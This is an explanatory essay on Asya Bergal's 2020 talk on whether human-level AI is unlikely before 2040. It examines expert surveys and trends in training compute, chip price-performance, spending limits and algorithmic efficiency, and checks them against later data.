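# Asya Bergal's 2020 talk on reasons to think human-level AI is unlikely soon

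## What did the talk ask, and what did it conclude?

Asya Bergal's *Reasons you might think human-level AI is unlikely to happen soon* is a 20-minute talk from June 2020 about when artificial intelligence might match human abilities. Bergal, then a researcher at AI Impacts, examined three reasons people give for thinking this will not happen within 20 years: expert opinion, limits on computing power, and the limits of current AI methods. Bergal found none of them decisive and declined to give a probability.

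Bergal gave the talk at EAGxVirtual 2020, an online conference of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Many of them count advanced AI among the largest risks to humanity's long-term future, so its timing affects how they spend their money and careers. The pandemic had forced the movement's conferences online that spring. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism (2020), which helped to run EAGxVirtual, the event took place on 13 and 14 June and had 1,424 attendees from 57 countries, more than any earlier event of the movement. After the talk, the moderator, Aaron Pang, asked Bergal listeners' questions, and her answers include some of her most testable statements.

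Bergal had a computer science degree from MIT and had worked as a trader and software engineer at Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm, and as a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker. According to AI Impacts, Katja Grace and Paul Christiano started the group in 2014 out of an experiment in comparing charitable causes by structured argument. AI Impacts studies the likely effects of human-level AI, including when it might arrive and how fast progress might be near that point, for researchers, philanthropists and policymakers whose decisions depend on the answers. With Robert Long and other colleagues, Bergal had recently interviewed researchers who were fairly optimistic about AI safety. AI Impacts reported that the conversations ended up covering timelines and the chance that current techniques would be enough to reach human-level AI, both subjects of the talk.

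Bergal spoke in a personal capacity and said that AI Impacts did not necessarily share the views in the talk. The disclaimer had some point, because Bergal concluded that expert surveys probably deserve little weight, and Grace, a colleague, had led the main one the talk discusses.

### The basic terms

*Human-level AI* here means AI that performs about as well as people across intellectual work. Bergal left open whether the system would have to match an average person or a specialist, and whether it would have to be cheap enough to replace workers. People who agree about the technology can give quite different dates because they answer these questions differently. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* similarly warns that people use all the terms in this family differently, including *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), *transformative AI* and *superintelligence*. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI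 board member, prefers "human-level AI" to "AGI" because it sounds vague, which prompts people to ask "human-level at what?" Pang's questions mostly used "AGI", and Bergal answered without distinguishing between the two terms.

*Timelines* are estimates of how long AI will take to reach a given level of ability, such as human level, or to transform the world. Someone with short timelines expects this soon.

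*Machine learning* is the branch of AI in which programs learn a skill from data rather than following rules a person wrote, as older programs did. *Deep learning* is the kind of machine learning behind most recent progress. It uses neural networks, which are many layers of simple numerical units with adjustable connections. During *training*, a computer repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the error in the output and shifts the connections slightly to reduce it. *Compute* is the amount of calculation this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Bergal used "current methods" to mean deep learning, or neural networks in general, and called the phrase fuzzily defined.

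### The 5% question

Bergal asked whether the chance of human-level AI within the next 20 years was below 5%. Twenty years from the talk is June 2040.

The talk addresses whether anyone can already come close to ruling out human-level AI arriving soon, which is a narrower question than when it will arrive. Someone who puts the chance of an early arrival at 10% and someone who puts it at 70% disagree about a great deal, but both would answer no. Answering yes requires putting the chance at 5% or less.

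A reason for doubting that human-level AI will come soon can be quite plausible and still not justify odds that low. For example, a sceptic might believe that a compute shortage would make human-level AI impossible before 2040, and that without a shortage the chance would be 30%. The sceptic's overall estimate is then 30% multiplied by the probability of no shortage, which is below 5% only if the sceptic is more than 83% sure that a shortage will come. If the chance without a shortage is 50%, the sceptic must be more than 90% sure.

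Bergal cared about the question because effective altruists should act differently if human-level AI is unlikely soon. The talk named five consequences. First, building a broad movement might become more important relative to finding the few people who could have an impact immediately. Second, fewer technically minded altruists should go into machine learning. Third, research on AI safety, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, should become more foundational. Bergal did not explain why, but the usual reasoning is that if human-level systems are decades away, they may have little in common with present ones, so work on general principles will keep its value longer than work on today's models.

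The fourth consequence was more time for institutional reform, which Bergal returned to when a listener asked about policy. Governments can legislate on what goes into AI, for example by regulating laboratories and makers of computing hardware. Because policy moves slowly, people need to be working on laws and cooperation now if timelines are short, but they can take the slower route if timelines are long.

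The last consequence concerned the effective altruism movement's reputation. If effective altruists say publicly that human-level AI is coming soon and it does not come, people may take them less seriously later, when the danger is closer. Bergal was unsure how real this problem was but worried about it. Unlike the other consequences, it depends on what the movement says in public. A group could prepare for a 10% chance of early arrival without announcing that arrival is near, and would lose little credibility if AI did not arrive early.

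Pang ended by asking whether donors should hold off on funding AI safety organisations, given the uncertainty about timelines. Bergal thought plausibly good work was worth funding now, partly because doing safety research helps to show which research to do next and partly because it helps the movement grow. Bergal also agreed with a listener that machine learning systems well short of human level could transform society and deserved attention. So the answer to the 5% question would affect which safety work to favour much more than whether to fund any.

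Bergal later went into movement-building, the first item on the list. According to Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, Bergal joined in April 2021 and works on building up the field that deals with global catastrophic risks. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a post from March 2026, Bergal argues that many people whom AI safety organisations now hire would do more good by founding or joining programmes that bring others into the field. Bergal reasons that a person who recruits an equally able friend roughly doubles their own lifetime contribution. This argument does not require human-level AI to be far away, which suggests that the case for movement-building depends less on long timelines than the 2020 list implies.

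### Three reasons and Bergal's verdicts

The three reasons were ones Bergal had heard, found interesting and spent time investigating. Bergal did not present them as a fair sample of what sceptics believe.

The argument from expert opinion is that a "privileged class of experts", especially people with long experience in the field, do not expect human-level AI soon. Bergal concluded that this is not obvious, even among the most experienced. Survey answers ranged from decades to centuries, depending on whom the researchers asked and how they phrased the question.

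The argument from compute is that AI developers will run short of compute before AI reaches human level. The compute used in the largest training runs had been growing more than tenfold each year, mainly because developers were spending more, and budgets cannot keep growing like that for long. Bergal's best guess was that growth in compute would slow at some point in the next 20 years, but Bergal was not sure that AI progress would slow much as a result, since better algorithms might compensate. Bergal was still working on this question and called it the defining one for future progress, as well as the most tractable.

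The doubt about methods has two versions. One is that deep learning lacks something human intelligence needs, which no amount of scale will supply. The other is that deep learning could reach human-level AI in principle, but the work will be so hard, and the profits along the way so small, that investors will give up first. Bergal saw no strong evidence for or against either. Bergal claimed no technical expertise to judge the individual arguments that deep learning is fundamentally insufficient, and offered only a non-expert opinion that the evidence was too weak to establish any of them.

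By the arithmetic above, these verdicts support neither a yes nor a confident no. Bergal refused to give an answer, partly because "my views on it vary wildly as I collect new evidence". During questions, Bergal gave the example of hardware. Until shortly before the talk, Bergal had thought cheaper hardware might make up for a slowdown in spending, but became more sceptical after looking carefully at the data on compute and noticing that the new companies designing AI chips had not been very successful so far. Bergal said "I'll change my mind again next week", but hoped to reach a stable view in the near term.

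These swings are themselves a weak argument against answering yes. A consistent forecaster's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, weighted by likelihood. Someone who sees a one-in-four chance of soon arriving at 20% should therefore already be at 5% or above. Bergal gave no figures for the swings, so we cannot run the calculation on Bergal's views, but a person whose opinion moves a lot with each new dataset will find it hard to stay below 5% throughout.

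### Statements that later events could test

Bergal expected the uncertainty to shrink quickly. At the end of the discussion of compute, Bergal thought that what large companies and start-ups produced over the next five years would be a good measure for thinking about AI progress over the next 20. Bergal similarly said of methods that research in the next five years would probably reveal a lot about what deep learning could do over the next 20. Both remarks make the middle of 2025 roughly the time to check, but Bergal did not say in advance which results would count as fast or slow.

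A listener's question about sudden jumps in progress led to a more structured test of whether human-level AI is near. Bergal took AI Impacts' research on such jumps to suggest that one was unlikely in AI, though possible. If progress is continuous and human-level AI arrives within 20 years, some concrete measure of AI, such as the economic value it produces, would have to rise from its present level to a very high one without a jump. Observers should then see fairly steep exponential growth along the way. If they look for that growth and don't find it, they should not expect human-level AI soon.

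If a measure is at 1% of the level expected with human-level AI, it must grow by about 26% a year to reach that level in 20 years. If it doubles every year, it gets there in less than seven. A low level is therefore weak evidence that human-level AI is far off, since a measure that doubles yearly and reaches its target in 2040 is still below 1% of that target in mid-2033. The growth rate is more informative, and Bergal's answer did depend on whether economic value was increasing much. Slow growth counts against early human-level AI, provided that the assumption of continuity holds. Fast growth is what one would expect if human-level AI were on its way, but it doesn't show that it is, because the growth could still stall.

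Pang also asked for a "canary in the coal mine", an advance that would show that human-level AI was ten years off. Bergal had no specific one, but would be much more optimistic about deep learning reaching AGI in 20 years if there were good evidence that its supposed theoretical limits were not real. For instance, researchers might learn to build simulated environments so good that a lack of training data stopped being a problem.

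Bergal planned to track investment and the number of researchers starting doctorates in machine learning for signs of the opposite outcome, an "AI winter" in which the field loses money and interest as it had in earlier decades. Investment appeared to be growing exponentially in June 2020, and Bergal wanted to see how the pandemic would affect it.

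## Do AI researchers think human-level AI is far off?

Bergal's main evidence on expert opinion was a mid-2016 survey of machine learning researchers, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). Grace and her colleagues wrote to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. They asked most respondents about *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is stricter than human-level AI, because the machines must beat people at every task and also cost less.

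Each respondent gave three estimates, such as the years by which the chance of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's estimates and then averaged the curves. The average reached 10% after nine years, in 2025, and 50% after 45 years, in 2061. The talk's deadline of June 2040 falls between those dates, so the average chance of HLMI by then was between 10% and 50%. Bergal showed the curve and said that the experts did seem to give more than a 5% chance.

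### How much the wording matters

Grace and colleagues asked a smaller group instead when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, which they called *full automation of labour*. The averaged curve reached 50% after 122 years, in 2138, 77 years later than for HLMI. If anything, the date should have been earlier, since jobs consist of tasks, and machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job.

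Answers also depended on whether people had to name a year or a probability. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), respondents asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing gave a median answer of 40 years, but those asked how likely it was within 40 years gave a median of only 30%.

The answer to the 5% question can depend on the wording. When respondents were asked for a probability within the next 20 years, the median was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for full automation of labour. Yet the averaged curve for full automation reached 10% after 20 years. This can happen when a minority gives much higher probabilities than the rest. If one person in five says 50% and everyone else says zero, the average is 10% and the median is zero.

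The gap between tasks and occupations has appeared in every round of the survey since. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, do not know what causes it. Respondents in the full-automation group first had to consider four specific jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and thinking through these examples may have made automation seem harder. Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or answered about when employers would adopt the machines rather than when automation would be feasible.

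Bergal gave expert surveys little weight because of this sensitivity to wording. In answer to a listener, Bergal added that a random technical expert might have no better view of the future than anyone else who had studied the question, and preferred to start from economic trends and data on compute. Bergal still favoured running such surveys often, because they are an easy starting point for someone who knows nothing about a field, and because researchers' perceptions of progress are interesting even if they are no evidence of actual progress.

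Grace, in a 2025 *FAQ* on the survey's methods, concedes that the experts' predictions are inconsistent and unreliable, but argues that there is no alternative to guessing. Policymakers rely on guesses about the future whether or not they say so, and the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than policymakers' unstated ones. Repeating the surveys is also useful because, if a given wording pushes answers in the same direction each time, the change from one survey to the next can be informative even when the predicted dates are not.

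### Extrapolating from past progress

Bergal was particularly interested in a method that avoids asking for dates. The economist Robin Hanson had suggested asking researchers how far their field had come during their time in it, as a fraction of the distance to human-level ability, and then assuming that the rest would go at the same speed. If a field covers a fraction *f* of the distance in *T* years, the whole journey takes *T*/*f* years. To get the time left from 2020, subtract the *T* years already spent and the years between the question and 2020:

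years left from 2020 = *T*/*f* − *T* − (2020 − year asked)

Bergal told the audience that Hanson's experts had said their fields had come 5–10% of the way to human-level AI in 20 years, and that this put human-level AI 300 to 400 years away. Only answers near 5% give a figure that high. An answer of 5% in 2012 implies a total of 400 years, which leaves 372 after subtracting the 20 years already spent and the eight from 2012 to 2020. An answer of 10% leaves 172.

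The 2016 survey included a similar question, so Bergal could compare the two groups. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, with Bergal as primary author, gives the results. Bergal excluded the four of the 111 respondents in 2016 who said their field had already reached or passed human level.

| Group | People | Median years left from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's informal survey, 2012–2017 | about 15 | 372 |
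| 2016 survey, all usable answers | 107 | 36 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the field | 8 | 142 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years in the field | 38 | 86 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years in the field | 69 | 24 |

Hanson had asked only people with at least 20 years in their field, which seems to explain part of the difference. But the 142-year figure for the 2016 veterans is doubtful. In the talk, Bergal said that these veterans had answered "in the 20% or 30% range", with a median forecast of about 140 years. For someone with exactly 20 years in the field, those answers imply only 76 and 43 years. A forecast of 142 years would require an answer of about 12%.

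Both statements can be true, because 142 is the median of eight separate extrapolations, each with its own *T* and *f*. A longer career lengthens the estimate. For example, 20% progress over 35 years leaves 136 years. Small fractions lengthen it even more, and one of the eight extrapolations exceeded 1,000 years. With so few people, one or two different answers could have moved the median by decades.

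Long forecasts such as 142 years come from other people extrapolating from experienced researchers' estimates of past progress, not from dates those researchers gave. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers for dates directly in 2016, neither seniority nor citation count predicted the answers. Time in the field had no significant effect in the 2023 survey either. So there is little sign that experienced researchers expect a much longer wait than their colleagues.

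Those extrapolations assume a constant speed, but many respondents thought progress was speeding up. In the 2016 survey, 67% said their field had moved faster in the second half of their time in it, as did four of the nine people who answered this question for Hanson. Bergal used this to reconcile the surveys. Suppose a field covers 5% of the distance in 15 slow years and another 15% in the next five. A researcher who was there throughout has seen 20% progress in 20 years and would extrapolate to another 80 years. A researcher who arrived for the last five would extrapolate to about 27. The newcomer's estimate is closer if the recent pace continues, but the veteran's may be closer if that pace was a temporary boom, caused for instance by a rapid rise in compute. AI Impacts also says newcomers may overrate the progress they have seen.

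The choice of subfields also matters. Hanson's experts worked on subjects such as knowledge representation and analogical reasoning, which did not appear in the 2016 survey of machine learning researchers. To turn dates for subfields into a date for human-level AI, Bergal assumed that it would arrive when the median subfield reached human level. It could come sooner if a few subfields are enough, or later if it depends on a subfield that does not exist yet. Respondents who named a broad field, such as machine learning as a whole, implied a median of 32 years, while those who named a narrow one, such as robotics, implied 44. This is puzzling because a broad field should take at least as long as its parts.

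A deeper objection is that progress may grow exponentially if the resources going into it do. An investor who starts with $1 and earns 10% a year needs about 121 years to reach $100,000, a tenth of the way to $1 million. The remaining $900,000 takes only 24 more years, whereas the formula would predict another 1,087. Similarly, the last 90% of the distance to human-level AI need not take nine times as long as the first 10%.

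This objection makes the 372-year forecast look implausible. If the computing power available to researchers grew a thousandfold in the 20 years before Hanson asked, another 372 years at that rate would multiply it by about 10⁵⁶. All the energy that has ever reached the Earth could not power that much computing on conventional computers. One could reply that AI needs ideas more than computing power. We also don't know how the experts measured distance. If they were already thinking in multiples, so that going from $1 to $10 counts as much as going from $100,000 to $1 million, the formula is fine. But an expert's answer of "5%" after two decades of exponential growth may well be compatible with human-level AI this century.

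The 36-year figure for all 107 respondents looks more reasonable. It implies 2056, which is also the median date respondents gave when asked to name a year for a 50% chance of HLMI. The other wordings gave different dates, though, so this agreement is only limited support for the figure.

### How expert opinion has moved since

Some experts were becoming more sceptical just before the talk. In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues resurveyed people who had answered in 2016 and found that the group's combined date for a 50% chance of HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076 (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). The comparison is loose because the 2019 team had changed the definition of HLMI, as AI Impacts notes in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

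AI Impacts repeated its own survey in 2022 and 2023 with nearly identical questions. Grace and colleagues give these combined forecasts:

| Survey | HLMI, 10% chance | HLMI, 50% chance | Full automation, 10% chance | Full automation, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

The 50% date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in little more than a year, a period that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The 2023 survey was much larger, with 2,778 respondents from six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that authors from the original two venues held very similar views to the rest, so the new sample probably does not explain the shift.

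In 2023, answers still depended on how the question was worded. People who named a year put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away, while people who named probabilities put it 34 years away. Even 34 years was less than the 37 years of the combined forecast in 2022, so the move towards earlier dates was visible despite the wording effect.

Published dates also depend on how analysts process the answers. Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts must use judgement both to fit a curve to each response and to combine the curves. If the answers about tasks and occupations count equally, the median expert gives a 20% chance that machines will be able to do them all by 2048.

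The Forecasting Research Institute now asks a standing panel similar questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the project, known as LEAP. The panel includes AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and *superforecasters*, who have strong records of predicting world events. In April and May 2026 the panel considered artificial general intelligence, which it took to mean a commercial system that beats a professional in the top 10% at no less than 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The definition allows the system to cost up to five times as much as the human labour it replaces.

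In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. The experts' forecasts imply roughly a 20% overall chance by 2039 (80% × 25%).

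The panel's date is later than the 2023 survey's 2047, even though the panel's standard is easier to meet than HLMI, which includes physical work and allows no extra cost. Counting the 20% chance that the panel doesn't agree this century makes its date later still. Part of the reason may be that the question requires a majority of the panel to agree, which could take time. The panel is also a different group of people from those surveyed.

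An earlier LEAP question caused a dispute over wording in 2025. The institute had described several scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked experts what share of the panel would say each was closest to what had happened. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The average expert answered 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that a share of panellists is not a probability. Someone certain that progress will be slower could still expect 23% of colleagues to judge it differently. The institute then corrected its report, according to a comment on its launch post, *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

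### Have the forecasters been too slow?

Most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Todd, who is on the LEAP panel, found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to earn a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

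The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in December 2024, with over 1,000 respondents. Grace's *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025, but Todd has since reported that the median researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Todd adds that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. The LEAP experts were closer, giving a median 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, such a problem by 2040.

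Most forecasters were right, though, to expect no large effects on economic output or employment by now. And at least one prominent forecast predicted progress that was too fast. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* and put measurable progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they revised to about 75% in July.

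These are mostly tests of forecasts a year or two ahead, on things that are easy to measure. The experts expected slower progress in mathematics than actually occurred. That is a reason to suspect that their dates for HLMI are too late rather than too early, but it doesn't show that they are equally wrong about a machine that can do every task, including wiring a house.

Some well-known forecasters now expect much earlier dates than the surveys suggest. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI would probably become so good at AI research in 2027 that a company would rather keep its AIs than the best human research team in the world, assuming nobody deliberately slowed things down much. The same month, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers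 within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away.

The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that AI would rapidly improve itself past every human expert before 2029. Patel and Erdil differ by about a decade, but both would answer no to the 5% question by a wide margin.

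In all three survey rounds, the combined forecast for HLMI by 2040 was above 10%, and in 2023 even the forecast for full automation of labour reached 10% by 2037. The best survey evidence that researchers think human-level AI is far off is the 2016 median answer of 0.01%, which came from asking about occupations and asking for a probability. A sceptic who relies on it has to explain why that wording should count more than the others. Someone who distrusts all the surveys, as Bergal was inclined to, can't use that answer either, and loses the main evidence that experts had ruled out human-level AI soon.

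## Will growth in computing power run out first?

Bergal's argument about compute starts from a chart in OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which shows that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. It rose more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017. Under Moore's law, by which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, it would have risen only sevenfold.

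Developers can put more compute into a training run by spending more money or by getting more calculation per dollar. Bergal estimated how the second factor, price-performance, had changed over time. Researchers first trained on ordinary processors, whose price-performance improved about 1.4-fold a year until around 2008 and 1.1-fold a year after that. Around 2012 they moved to graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once. The chipmaker Nvidia put the gain at 35-fold for at least one task, but researchers could make that switch only once. GPUs then improved about 1.2-fold a year until 2016. From 2016 to 2020, as companies designed chips specially for deep learning, Bergal estimated a gain of 1.5- to 3-fold, which Bergal treated as a yearly rate later in the talk.

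Dividing 11.5 by these rates gives a rough estimate of how fast spending grew: almost tenfold a year before 2016, and between four- and eightfold a year afterwards. Developers could use all the chips this money bought to train a single model only because parallel training had improved. Between 2012 and 2016 a training run might use one to eight GPUs, but by about 2018 engineers could split one run across hundreds.

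### How long could spending keep rising?

The most expensive training run of 2018 cost around $10 million. Bergal took $200 billion, about 1% of US GDP, as the most that anyone might spend on one, and spending that much would probably require strong interest from a government. This limit is 20,000 times the 2018 cost. If computing power grew 11.5-fold a year through increased spending alone, spending would reach the limit in about four years, in 2022.

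Better chips would delay this. If price-performance tripled every year, the top of Bergal's range, spending would need to grow only 3.8-fold a year and could keep doing so for a little over seven years, until 2025. If price-performance grew 1.5-fold a year, spending could keep up for less than five years. Once spending hit its limit, compute could grow only as fast as price-performance, unless the limit rose. Staying on the old trend until 2040 would require price-performance to improve about sevenfold every year, even if developers could spend the full $200 billion.

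Bergal doubted that chips could improve even threefold a year for long. Designing a chip for deep learning means rearranging its circuits to suit one kind of calculation, and the gains from this must eventually end. When asked about physical limits, Bergal expected more exotic designs, such as stacking transistors in three dimensions or computing with light, to bring improvements before those limits became the main constraint. But Bergal did not expect the old rates of progress to return.

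A few months before the talk, Bergal was the primary author of an AI Impacts study of chip prices, *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020). The study uses 38,138 price records for 352 GPUs, collected between 2011 and early 2020. Bergal divided each price by the chip's theoretical peak speed, removed the cheapest 5% of records to exclude brief discounts, and fitted an exponential curve to the lowest remaining prices. The study covers the cost of buying chips, but not electricity or cloud rental.

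The result depended on the type of arithmetic. For single-precision arithmetic, which stores each number in 32 bits, the price of a given amount of performance fell tenfold in about 17 years. The same drop took about ten years for half-precision arithmetic, which uses 16 bits and is accurate enough for much of deep learning, and only about five for half-precision *fused multiply-adds*, which multiply two numbers and add a third in one step. Neural networks use this operation constantly, and Nvidia had begun to build special circuits for it. Bergal suspected that half-precision arithmetic was partly catching up because chipmakers were giving it more of the chip's area, and that the underlying technology had not improved so quickly.

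In 2022, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, examined 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that single-precision price-performance doubled every 2.46 years. Half-precision performance improved at a similar rate. Epoch AI criticised Bergal's fastest trend because, by its count, the trend was based on only nine data points.

| Estimate | Time for a tenfold gain | Gain per year |
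|---|---|---|
| Bergal, single precision | 17 years | 15% |
| Bergal, half precision | 10 years | 26% |
| Bergal, half-precision fused multiply-add | 5 years | 58% |
| Epoch AI, all GPUs | 8.2 years | 33% |
| Epoch AI, GPUs common in machine learning | 6.9 years | 40% |

Based on the table, the top of the talk's range looks much too high. Even the disputed five-year trend is a gain of only 1.6-fold a year, about half the threefold gain that would have postponed the limit to 2025. At Epoch AI's gain of 33% a year, sustaining OpenAI's trend would have required spending to grow almost ninefold a year, and spending would have reached the limit by early 2023.

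### What happened to training compute

The trend had probably broken before Bergal spoke. The forum post *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* compares OpenAI's chart with estimates for later models. The compute used in the largest training run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, while the old trend implied about ten doublings. Bergal had added GPT-3 to the chart, a language model that OpenAI published shortly before the talk, and by the post's estimates it was far below the old line.

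Growth then resumed at a slower rate. Epoch AI (2026) estimates it at fivefold a year for leading language models since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) reports 4.4-fold growth a year for notable models since 2010, which suggests that the 11.5-fold growth a year OpenAI measured was unusually fast.

GPT-3 took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations to train. If the largest training runs had kept growing 11.5-fold a year, as in the old trend, the largest in 2026 would have taken about 7 × 10²⁹. The largest run that Epoch AI lists, for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶. This is some 1,700 times as much as GPT-3 took, but less than a thousandth of the trend's figure for 2026.

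Some leading models used even less. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took under 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that had advanced the state of the art. Kaplan added that outside estimates of Anthropic's training compute had usually been too high. Anthropic has clarified that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the initial one, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. Vladimir Nesov replied there that "most" leaves room for the company's largest models to have used more. Anthropic may also be unusual, since its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that it believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

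So Bergal was right that growth would slow, but spending had not reached the limit. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of the period, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a developer achieves 40% of that speed and pays $2 an hour for each chip, a run as large as Grok 4's, at 5 × 10²⁶ operations, costs roughly $700 million. A run of 10²⁶ operations, more than most of the 2026 Claude models used, costs about $140 million. If the largest run of 2026 was five times the size of Grok 4's, it cost around $3.5 billion at the same prices. The assumptions could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but even $7 billion is less than a twentieth of $200 billion.

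Total spending by AI companies is much larger, because it also pays for experiments and for running models for customers. Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 separates the final training run of each released model from the experiments used to prepare for it. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI reports that capital spending on AI across the industry is approaching $1 trillion a year. That is about five times Bergal's limit, but it buys data centres that serve many companies and purposes for years, so it doesn't mean that anyone could or would spend $200 billion on one model.

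At the current pace, the limit is a few years away. If price-performance still improves by 33% a year, spending on a run must grow about 3.8-fold a year for compute to grow fivefold a year. This spending includes the cost of using the same chips for longer. Starting from $700 million in mid-2025, it would reach $200 billion around the end of 2029.

The supply of chips may become a constraint before then. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, half as fast as the compute of the largest training runs. Leading developers can keep increasing their runs faster than the chip supply grows only by devoting a growing share of the world's chips to them. Epoch AI argues that most AI compute probably still goes to other uses, so developers have some room to do this. But it also argues that scaling can continue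 only if the whole build-out accelerates, which would require dramatic economic changes now that spending is so high.

If spending does stop growing at the end of 2029, most of the growth in compute before Bergal's deadline will have happened by then. The largest training run would grow roughly 900-fold from Grok 4 to the end of 2029, then only about 20-fold more by June 2040. People who think compute drives AI progress should therefore expect human-level AI to be more likely in the next few years than in the decade after.

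### Would slower growth in compute slow progress?

Bergal left this question open because better algorithms might make up for a shortage of compute. Their contribution is usually measured as *algorithmic efficiency*, or how little compute it takes to reach a given level of ability. If last year's methods needed 10²⁵ operations to reach a certain test score and this year's need 2 × 10²⁴, efficiency has risen fivefold. Epoch AI prefers to call this software progress because better training data also contributes to it.

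To estimate the rate, researchers have to separate the effect of better methods from that of larger training runs, because developers usually change both at once. Epoch AI does this by combining many tests into a single scale of ability, then comparing models' scores with the compute used to train them. If a new model is more capable than an older one trained with equal compute, Epoch attributes the difference to software. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach and estimates that efficiency rises about sixfold a year.

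If that is right, software has recently contributed slightly more than compute. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. The timing of progress also suggests that it does not depend on compute alone. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before, but training compute had not accelerated in the same way. The faster improvement roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its own attempts.

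Multiplying growth in compute by growth in efficiency gives growth in *effective compute*, the amount of compute the old methods would have needed for the same result. At present this is about 5 × 6, or 30-fold a year. If spending stopped growing, so that compute grew by only 33% a year while efficiency still rose sixfold, effective compute would grow eightfold a year. If each tenfold increase in effective compute brings a similar improvement, progress would then continue at about 60% of its present pace.

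That estimate assumes efficiency would keep rising at the same rate without much more compute. Neil Thompson's research group at MIT has given the best reasons to doubt this assumption, and Bergal recommended two of its forthcoming papers. One of them, *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020), argued that progress in deep learning depended so heavily on compute that further progress was becoming unaffordable.

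Part of the argument is statistical. Making a model *k* times more accurate takes at least *k*² times as much data. Deep learning works best when the number of adjustable connections grows along with the data, so the model must also become *k*² times larger. Training compute grows with the product of the two, or *k*⁴, so halving the error would take at least 16 times as much compute. In practice it has taken far more. Thompson's group found that compute for image recognition had grown with about the ninth power of performance, so halving the error took around 500 times as much. An increase of that size would take about four years if compute grew fivefold a year, but 22 years if it grew only with price-performance.

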